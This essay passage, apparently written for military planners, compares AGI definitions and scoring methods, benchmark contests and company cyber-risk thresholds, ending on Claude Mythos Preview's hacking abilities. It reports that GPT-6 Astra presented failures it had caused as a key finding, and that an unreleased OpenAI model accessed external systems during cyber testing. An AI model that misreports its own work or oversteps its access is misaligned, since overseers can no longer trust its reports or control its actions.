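Separating capability from autonomy is useful for armed forces. A very capable model might only summarise reports for a staff officer, while a much cruder system flies a weapon to its target unsupervised. But Morris and colleagues pair the highest level of autonomy only with exceptional AGI and superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that a fully self-driving car would probably be a narrow system. They assume that AI at this level acts as people want and knows when to consult them, but armies may deploy autonomous weapons that don't meet those conditions. South Korea's Cheongeom missile can already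 pick out some targets without an operator, and its AI is very narrow. A planner who used this pairing to predict when autonomous weapons would arrive would expect them far too late.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel handle this better by rating autonomy and generality independently. They rate Waymo as more autonomous but less general than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also rate "efficacy", which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with whether those surroundings are simulated, physical or reachable only through people. A system that can take a few limited actions in the physical world gets the same efficacy rating as one with moderate influence over human decisions. A simple armed drone and an influential targeting adviser could therefore rank equally, which seems a reasonable warning against worrying only about the drone.

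The 2023 examples for this scale are also dated. Morris and colleagues listed autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's current description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". They also note that there is no standard set of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics, including autonomy, so this scale lacks measurements too.

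### The ten abilities

Burnell and colleagues took their list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. They call the items faculties and divide each into smaller abilities. Eight are basic:

- Perception is taking in and processing information from the senses. For AI it also includes text that the system receives directly, without having to see it on a page.
- Generation is producing outputs, such as text, speech, movements or commands to a computer.
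- Attention is focusing on what matters, which includes ignoring distractions and noticing unexpected changes.
- Learning is acquiring knowledge or skills through experience, study or instruction.
- Memory is storing and retrieving information over time, and discarding what is out of date.
- Reasoning is drawing valid conclusions by logic or inference.
- Metacognition is knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it. A system with good metacognition has a realistic idea of when it is likely to be wrong.
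- Executive functions keep behaviour directed at a goal. They include planning, holding back a habitual response and switching between approaches.

The other two are composites that draw on several of the eight. Problem solving is finding effective solutions to problems in a particular domain. Social cognition is interpreting social information and responding appropriately, and it covers cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. Burnell and colleagues note that persuasion and deception could count as harmful, so a higher score isn't always desirable.

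Google DeepMind's researchers hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten cognitive abilities will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. This is a much stricter standard than "most tasks". By this standard, Osprey, with two weak abilities, would not match the generality of human intelligence, even if the other eight were excellent.

Learning may be the most demanding ability on the list. Many current systems learn only during training or within a single session, but Burnell and colleagues think a robust system should keep acquiring knowledge and skills and retain them. A staff assistant that has to be told every morning about last week's change of plan would not meet this standard, even if it understood the change perfectly each time.

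### How the testing would work

Under the proposed procedure, evaluators test the system on many tasks for each ability, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and calculate what percentage of them the system outperforms on each ability.

Burnell and colleagues set demanding conditions for the tasks. Each task should isolate one ability, so that a poor score points to a particular weakness. The tasks should remain private, because a model may have memorized answers that appeared in its training data. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for machines. Formats should vary, because a system can do well on multiple-choice questions but poorly on other formats.

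The result is a cognitive profile, and the paper uses profiles of hypothetical systems to illustrate three patterns. A system below the human median on one or more abilities will probably struggle in some real-world settings. A system above the median on all ten abilities will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample on every ability, but the paper still calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

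Burnell and colleagues keep the ten results separate, whereas *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives its ten cognitive components equal weight and combines them into a percentage score. Each ability still needs its own score, made from many tasks. The simplest method is to combine the task results directly. Item response theory, a more sophisticated method, estimates ability while accounting for each question's difficulty. With either method, Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to report the uncertainty, which comes from badly designed tasks, tasks that measure something other than the intended ability, and the tendency of AI systems to give different answers to the same question.

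### What the Kaggle contest produced

Much of the list lacked good tests, so DeepMind asked the public to write some. DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, offered $200,000 for tests of the five abilities where Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The competition ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), by one entrant, its premise was that existing benchmarks mix up recall with reasoning, so nobody can tell whether a model has solved a new problem or recognised an old one.

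*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is a first-hand account of Turn Bench, one of the winning entries in the executive functions track. Turn Bench consists of simple turn-based games in which the situation changes partway through. In one set, the player chooses each turn between gathering resources by hand and spending several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Then the goal changes, and a good player may have to abandon the farm. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model put five days into a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", but concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

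The other set is a simplified battle between two teams of three creatures, with hidden rules about which creature beats which. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B found its best match-up on the third turn, but then spent about ten turns rechecking worse ones. By the time it settled on the best one, the rules had reversed, and it did not explore again.

These failures of planning and flexibility are familiar in the military too. Staff colleges warn officers about persisting with a plan because of what they have already put into it. The models were fairly small, though, and stronger ones may well do better.

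Turn Bench falls far short of the measurement the framework requires. Its designer tried the games on five people, all of whom found them easy. The share of them that a system outperforms can only be a multiple of 20%, which is too coarse to distinguish the 90th percentile from the 99th. The designer also acknowledges that scores depend on elicitation and that there is no evidence yet that success in the games carries over to real work.

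Other entries used their own scales. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 items each, in three runs. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58, and Google's small Gemma model scored 0.30. These scores rank the models against one another but don't show what percentage of people any of them would beat.

One of the four $25,000 grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The opinion piece also repeats a complaint from users of the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was obviously written by an AI. This is weak evidence about the contest's quality, because an AI-written entry could still describe a sound test, and only checking the test would show whether it is sound. But the complaint shows why the framework asks for independent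 audits, which a month-long competition could hardly provide.

### Whether the list completes the ladder

The 2026 framework fills some gaps in the ladder. It specifies that "general" should cover ten abilities and their many subdivisions. It also includes a method for finding a human percentile, and it reports weak abilities separately so that strong ones don't obscure them.

The cognitive framework does not complete the levels of AGI, partly because the two use different comparison groups. The levels compare a system with people who have the relevant skill, while the framework uses a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. If only five in every hundred people in that sample can write computer code, a system that codes worse than all five is still at the 95th percentile of the sample, because the other 95 can't code at all. The discrepancy would be small for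 attention or everyday memory, which nearly all adults have, but it could be enormous for the specialist knowledge that many military jobs require, which the framework includes under memory.

The two also differ on what a test should look like. Morris and colleagues want realistic tasks that people value, and they doubt that tests from human psychology will transfer well to machines. Burnell and colleagues want tasks that isolate one ability at a time, though real jobs almost always require several at once. Both aims are reasonable, but a set of scores for separate abilities is not a measure of how well a system would do a job. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each ability relates to performance in practical work.

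The framework also doesn't set a pass mark. It describes what a profile above the median on all ten cognitive abilities would suggest, but doesn't equate that profile with Competent AGI or any other level.

Nobody appears to have used the levels and the list of abilities together to rate a 2026 model. In its September 2026 review of the claims about GPT-6 Astra, AGI Society names the levels as one framework among many and finds that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence have never been tested on Astra. The published results would not be enough to assign Astra a level, because they don't show what percentage of people it outperforms. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without human results on the same tasks, 41.4% could be anything from below most office workers' scores to above all of them.

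My guess is that the best 2026 models are at least Competent if "most tasks" means more than half, but that a strict rule might still keep them at Emerging because they are weak in areas such as learning over long periods. Planners still lack a firm rating after three years of work on definitions.

### Judging a system without looking inside it

Both papers judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it. Gubrud's 1997 definition required systems to be practically useful and to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". Morris and colleagues drop the comparison with the brain because modern language models perform well without learning as humans do.

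Defining AGI by what a system can do lets planners prepare for its capabilities without first settling whether it understands or is conscious. Outward performance may also be the only evidence available, since companies often keep the inner workings of their systems secret and a foreign military certainly would. The definition also helps planners avoid dismissing a system as "not really thinking" while it does the work of an analyst.

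Neither paper can entirely leave out a system's inner process. Burnell and colleagues write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, but if a pattern-matching system and a reasoning system gave the same answers to every question, they would differ only in their process. They also list generating internal thoughts as an ability, though they concede that it may be impossible to evaluate.

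A planner mainly loses the ability to predict how a model will behave outside the test. The Turn Bench games are a small example. A score would record two defeats, but the models' written reasoning suggested that one had kept to a failing plan and the other had wasted time confirming what it had already established. These problems call for different precautions. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model, but it gives a planner more information than a percentile. Morris and colleagues accept that research into the internal mechanisms of AI models may eventually make it possible to measure process.

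Burnell and colleagues also treat what a system tends to do, including its willingness to take risks and its alignment with human values, as separate from its capabilities and in need of its own tests. Two systems with identical profiles on all ten abilities could differ greatly in how readily they recommend escalation. Speed is not among the ten either, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it anyway. It matters in uses such as missile defence, where a correct answer is useless if it comes a minute late.

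Reliability is another gap. In November 2026 DeepMind launched a separate benchmark for it, Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It tests whether models get simple everyday questions right every time, not just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A system that is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, has about an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers. People make mistakes too, so such a system could still rank at a high percentile, but an officer who relies on it all day should expect errors.

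Finally, a profile describes a whole system, including its tools and the software around the model. Burnell and colleagues admit that this makes intelligence depend on the equipment, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 are an example of this. A planner could therefore learn little from a published profile about what a rival could do with the same model and better tools. For a system that the planner's own side intends to use, a profile cannot replace testing the actual workflow from end to end, which Burnell and colleagues consider critical.

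## Scoring AI against tests of human cognitive ability

Google DeepMind's framework gives a system ten separate scores and leaves open how to combine them. *A Definition of AGI*, an earlier paper published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, combines a similar list into one score from 0% to 100%. A score of 100% means AGI, an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". GPT-4, from 2023, gets 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, gets 57%. A single percentage is convenient as an intermediate threshold because a planner could pick a figure such as 75% and wait for a model to reach it, though whether that would work depends on what goes into the percentage.

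### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The score's structure comes from a theory of human abilities based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. For example, if people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but are only slightly better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, vocabulary and history probably draw on one ability and shape rotation on another.

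Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory summarises about a century of this work. Raymond Cattell and John Horn distinguished fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from the knowledge they build up through education and experience. John Carroll later arranged abilities in three levels, and CHC theory merges the two schemes. General intelligence is at the top, because people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others. The middle level contains the broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, and the bottom level contains more than 80 narrow ones, such as spotting the rule behind a series. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, in a table by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

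Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly. The theory also predates the argument over whether chatbots are intelligent. Aguilera Briones points out that it fixes the list of abilities in advance, so a developer can't pass by doing well on a favourable subset. But somebody still has to adapt the tests to machines, weight the results and certify a pass, and Aguilera Briones argues that they should disclose those choices.

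*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that researchers continually reorganise the theory. The psychologists Canivez and Youngstrom challenged it in 2019 on empirical and clinical grounds.

### Ten components and one percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill, because they want to measure the mind separately from its sensors and limbs. They group the remaining abilities into ten components worth 10 points each. They then divide each component into narrower abilities with their own points, and the AGI score is the total. The paper describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand, but graders may disagree.

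| Component | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the constant that makes an integral equal 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt | 0 | 7 |
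| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Avoid inventing details of a South African campaign by Napoleon | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that can't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
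| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 come from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked, and another 13 come from reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5 did not improve on speed or on either kind of long-term memory. Neither model could retain new information from one day to the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI. Both could quickly produce ideas from what they had learned in training, but they scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning and on inferring unstated rules.

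GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of adults. The published score tables cover two models and no people, so the score lacks the kind of human baseline that Burnell and colleagues want. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every component, so an ordinary graduate might well score below 100%. The score also depends on elicitation. GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, and a setting that takes longer on each question might gain points for reasoning but lose some for speed.

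Nobody seems to have published a score for any 2026 model. The website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores in November. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC-AGI puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten components, so GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it would earn some of the points GPT-5 missed there. The result provides little evidence about the other nine components, and AGI Society notes that even the benchmark's creators caution against treating success on it as proof of AGI.

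### Averages and bottlenecks

Hendrycks and colleagues' formula adds up points across abilities, so strength in mathematics can make up for weakness in memory. A system that can't store any new memories could still reach 90%. This conflicts with their own comparison of the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. They acknowledge that such a total could mislead, and recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile alongside it.

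Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the formula instead, using a family of averages called generalized means:

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on component $i$, from 0 to 1, and $n$ is the number of components. $M_p$ is the average of the scores after each is raised to the power $p$, with that average then raised to the power $1/p$. The exponent $p$ controls how far strong scores can make up for weak ones. At $p=1$, $M_p$ is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of all the scores multiplied together. At $p=-1$, it is the harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of $1/s_i$. As $p$ falls further, $M_p$ approaches the lowest score.

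Merlin, an invented system, scores 0.90 on nine components and 0.05 on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 0.90 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.815, and its geometric mean is about 0.67. For the harmonic mean, the nine strong scores add 9 / 0.90 = 10 to the sum of $1/s_i$ and the weak score adds 1 / 0.05 = 20, which gives 10 / 30, or about 0.33. For comparison, Harrier, another invented system, scores 0.70 on every component, and the intermediate threshold is set at 0.70.

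| Aggregation rule | Merlin | Harrier | Crosses 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.815 | 0.70 | Both |
| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.70 | Harrier |
| Average of $M_p$ from $p=-1$ to $p=1$ | 0.63 | 0.70 | Harrier |
| Harmonic mean | 0.33 | 0.70 | Harrier |
| Lowest score | 0.05 | 0.70 | Harrier |

Only the arithmetic mean puts Merlin over the threshold and ranks it above Harrier. The rules also respond very differently to progress. If Merlin's weak component improves from 0.05 to 0.15, its arithmetic mean rises by 0.01, while its harmonic mean rises from 0.33 to 0.60.

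Fourati's coherence score is the average of the generalized mean $M_p$ as $p$ runs from −1 to 1. The argument for it is that mental abilities depend on one another; in people, for example, poor working memory limits reasoning and learning. GPT-5's generalized mean is 58% at $p=1$ (one percentage point above the published total), 50% at $p=0.5$, 16% at $p=0$ and nearly zero at $p=-0.5$ and below. It averages about 46% over the positive values of $p$ and about 1% over the negative ones, so the coherence score is about 24%. GPT-4's coherence score is 7%.

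The 24% depends heavily on two scoring choices unrelated to GPT-5's performance. One is how to handle its zero for memory storage, since a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one-millionth. With that floor, the ten published scores give a geometric mean of 15% and a coherence score of 23%. A floor of 1% would raise the mean to 39% and the coherence score to about 36%.

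The other choice is how to divide memory. McGrew's table lists long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split them into two components. If GPT-5's scores of 0 and 4 on these are merged into one component with a score of 2, its arithmetic mean rises only from 57% to 61%, while its coherence score rises from 23% to 54%. The arithmetic mean penalizes weaknesses less, but it is also much less sensitive to how psychologists draw their categories.

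Fourati also compares the scores with results on other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle set, one version of GPT-5 got about 18% and another about 10%. Both results are closer to GPT-5's 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, because it covers only two models, each matched to a different benchmark, and the percentages depend on how hard the benchmark's designers made the questions.

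Strict rules can also give absurd results. A deaf adult who scored 0.90 on every component except hearing would have an arithmetic mean of 0.81 but, with Fourati's floor, a geometric mean of about 0.23. Such a severe penalty makes sense only if the task requires the missing ability.

### Whether the tests measure the same abilities in machines

GPT-4 scored zero for recognising letters, on tasks like filling in the gap in "do_r", but got full marks for writing. This combination would be bizarre in a person, who has to learn letters before writing an essay. GPT-4 struggled with letters because it processes text in chunks called tokens, which often cover several letters. The zero reflects a real weakness, but it doesn't mean GPT-4 can't read, as a teacher would usually conclude about a pupil with the same score.

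A test designed for people can also overstate a machine's ability. Remembering a list of nonsense words is hard for people because they have to hold the words in mind, whereas a language model still has the list in its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks on working memory for text, even though GPT-5 is much better at handling long documents. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and say the improvement shows up in the reading score instead.

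This problem is serious because Hendrycks and colleagues want to find out whether AI has the underlying abilities that people have, whereas Burnell and colleagues ask only what a system can accomplish. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, draws on the principle from educational testing that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. By that principle, although a century of data on people supports conclusions about people, conclusions about machines need separate evidence, such as a finding that models with higher scores also do better at something outside the test.

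Hendrycks and colleagues cite 2024 studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in training. This resembles the pattern that led psychologists to propose general intelligence. However, larger training runs usually involve more data on every subject, which could produce the same pattern without any human-like structure of abilities.

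Models may also have been trained on the test questions. Psychologists keep many intelligence tests confidential so that people can't see the questions beforehand, but the sample tasks for the AGI score are public. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies sometimes train on material very similar to a test, and advise graders to reword the questions or use similar but distinct ones. They also say that solving their examples isn't enough to show that a system can do the task in general.

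Figures from Mercor, which sells data for training and testing AI, suggest that models may score much lower on fresh questions. Mercor added its own tasks to GDPval, a public test of professional tasks, and five models scored between 13 and 27 points lower on the extended version. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest of the five on the public tasks, at 78.6%, and highest on the extended version, at 65.3%. The new tasks may just be harder, but the change in ranking makes it plausible that some models had benefited from the original tasks being public.

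Rewording questions is a limited check because the average score can stay stable while individual answers change substantially. Reynolds reports data from 32 combinations of model and benchmark in which researchers added irrelevant text to the questions. The median change in the total score was under one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by an average of nearly seven points in the median case.

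### Equal weights and outside memory

The ten components have equal weights, but the abilities inside them do not. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat, while calculus is worth 2. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to reward breadth, and that other schemes could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* instead takes five areas from the same theory, scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1, and moves memory and speed into a separate measure of performance. Under that scheme, GPT-5's lack of memory storage wouldn't lower its generality score.

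Developers make up for a model's weak memory storage by putting huge amounts of text into its input, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive, strain the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. In their view, search finds facts but does not replace learning from experience.

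These workarounds have since become more effective. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its reasoning was preserved between requests, and Google DeepMind's agents played a single Minecraft game for over a day. The objection may still hold for jobs that take weeks. Excluding such aids makes sense when comparing AI with the human mind, but not when judging what a rival's headquarters could do.

### Scores and performance at work

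Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score is not a direct predictor of automation. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, helped to develop a separate test for that purpose, the Remote Labor Index. It measures the share of real freelance projects on which evaluators judge an AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's, according to the center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the index launched, in the same month as GPT-5's 57% score, the best agent reached 2.5%, according to a reprint of the same post. Newer models do substantially better. The two percentages measure different things, and a planner who read 57% as "can do over half the work" would have been badly wrong.

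The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a first round in October 2026, in which Epoch graded the output against the standards it expects of staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) explains that the round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

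Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their word limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The 65% figure is slightly pessimistic in one respect, because Epoch had removed a basic charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first attempt.

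Newer models also fell short of the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met it in November, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. Those two had roughly equal index scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Epoch is one small research organisation, so the gap might be different in another office.

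An overall index score can also hide areas where the lower-scoring model is stronger. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the older Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 in software engineering.

Which AI model performs best depends on the type of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but calls it bad at software engineering. The researchers chose fields where they expect the most advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out government.

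These results don't show whether a higher AGI score goes with better work, because the models at Epoch have no AGI scores. Only GPT-4 and GPT-5 have been scored, which is too little data to find out.

### A staff officer's planning job

Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat their total score as a warning of danger. They separately list kinds of "strategically relevant" AI that could arrive before or after AGI, such as one that can engineer a pandemic pathogen or run a cyber campaign against power grids and defence networks. They define each kind by a task it can do. A planner can also start from a less dramatic task and ask which parts of the cognitive profile it requires.

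In an invented case, a staff officer in a brigade headquarters has three nights to get a battalion across a river. The table matches the main parts of the officer's job to abilities in the AGI score. The matching is a judgement, but the points are those published for GPT-5.

| Part of the job | Ability in the AGI score | GPT-5's points |
|---|---|---|
| Read the orders and reports | Reading comprehension | 3 of 3 |
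| Calculate fuel, loads and timings | Arithmetic | 2 of 2 |
| Put the moves in sequence | Planning | 1 of 1 |
| Judge what the enemy commander expects | Theory of mind | 2 of 2 |
| Write the order | Writing | 3 of 3 |
| Find a route on the map | Visual reasoning and spatial scanning | 0 of 3 |
| Recall on the third night what changed on the first | Long-term memory storage | 0 of 10 |
| Include only bridges that exist | Avoiding invented facts | 0 of 4 |
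| Notice that the enemy has changed its pattern | Adaptation | 0 of 1 |

GPT-5 gets full marks in five rows and nothing in four. Averaging the rows gives 56%, almost exactly its overall score, while adding up the points gives 11 out of 29, or 38%. Neither figure is much use to the brigade, because even a clearly written order fails if it sends tanks over a bridge that GPT-5 has made up. This job needs a minimum score for each ability in the table. Calculus and musical judgement, which count towards the AGI score, can be ignored.

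A perfect score can also mislead. The sample planning task is to arrange a 14-day holiday in three European cities with a limited choice of direct flights. It tests whether a model can satisfy several constraints at once, but not whether it can plan against an enemy who is trying to disrupt the plan.

Equipment could compensate for some of the zero scores. The headquarters could give the model a running log, a database of surveyed bridges and route-finding software, just as human officers already depend on logs and maps. The aids would need testing along with the model. For example, if engineers report on the first night that the northern bridge can't carry tanks, the system has to find that entry on the third night and infer that it rules out the current plan.

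Even a pass in every row wouldn't show that the system can plan a river crossing. Reynolds argues that sound separate findings don't necessarily support a sound conclusion about the whole job. In a constructed example, lawyers review memos drafted by an AI assistant, and serious defects remain in 1 of 200 memos on one kind of employment question but in 18 of 200 on another. A system that plans river crossings well might likewise plan withdrawals poorly, so the brigade would need to test each kind of operation in a full exercise that includes the officers who would check the plans.

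Astra's error at Epoch does not clearly fit anywhere in the table. A headquarters would make a comparable mistake if it gave its scouts the wrong radio frequency, heard nothing from them, and reported that there was no enemy across the river. A full exercise could expose the mistake, because the umpires would know where the enemy was.

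## Claude Mythos Preview and the threshold for cyber attack

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company decided not to release it to the public. The decision depended on what someone could do with the model to other people's computers, not on how closely it resembled a human mind. Sarma and colleagues had expected some dangerous abilities, including cybersecurity, to arrive before AGI, and this is the clearest case so far.

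A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. An attacker needs both. The most valuable vulnerabilities are "zero-days", which the software's developers don't yet know about.

### Developers' danger thresholds

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

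For cyber attack, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the general risk as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems".

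Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the cyber level when it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company then has to review the case for the model's safety before launching it externally.

Anthropic has moved away from this approach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy matched capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) devotes much of its text to regular risk reports and their external review, and puts its notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. The October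 2024 version listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without a fixed threshold, and suggested tiered access for models that were very good at them. Anthropic did roughly that with Mythos Preview, though its announcement doesn't mention the policy.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by reference to harm or a target rather than a human baseline. The same model therefore becomes less dangerous if defenders repair their systems. The thresholds can also take effect before anyone has proved that a model meets them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in its unreleased Astra model. The Metaculus question, by contrast, stays open until someone demonstrates that a model passes.

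After that announcement, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports, OpenAI said on 18 August that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company tightened its controls, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company was saying that Astra had reached the critical threshold and would soon be widely available, with its strongest cyber abilities initially limited to trusted testers. The release plan came 25 days after the first doubt. A defence ministry that relied on these thresholds would depend on rules that the company can rewrite while a model is crossing them.

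### The restriction of Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to the model to large technology firms, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

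Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The developers had fixed both by the time of the announcement. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

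On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model similar to Mythos Preview, to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to trusted partners. According to mythos.one, an unofficial site that collects the company's announcements, high-risk requests to Fable 5 are passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The initial partners therefore had a head start of nine weeks over the public, plus several weeks of testing before the April announcement. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who often need to do what the safeguards block.

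A company that announces its product is too powerful to sell is also advertising it. Some outsiders were able to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, and their results support part of Anthropic's account, although a sceptic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model.

### What outside testers found

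Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. The model did somewhat better than earlier models at capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The improvement was much larger in simulated attacks with many steps.

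The institute builds an artificial network for these simulations and gives the AI a goal, which the AI has to reach by finding and completing the whole chain of actions alone. Mythos Preview completed one such simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. A 30% success rate would be too low for a staff assistant, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If the attempts are independent, five of them give an 83% chance of at least one success. Failures in a real attack might alert the defenders, though, so later attempts would probably be harder. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, stresses that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, a category that is supposed to include military networks.

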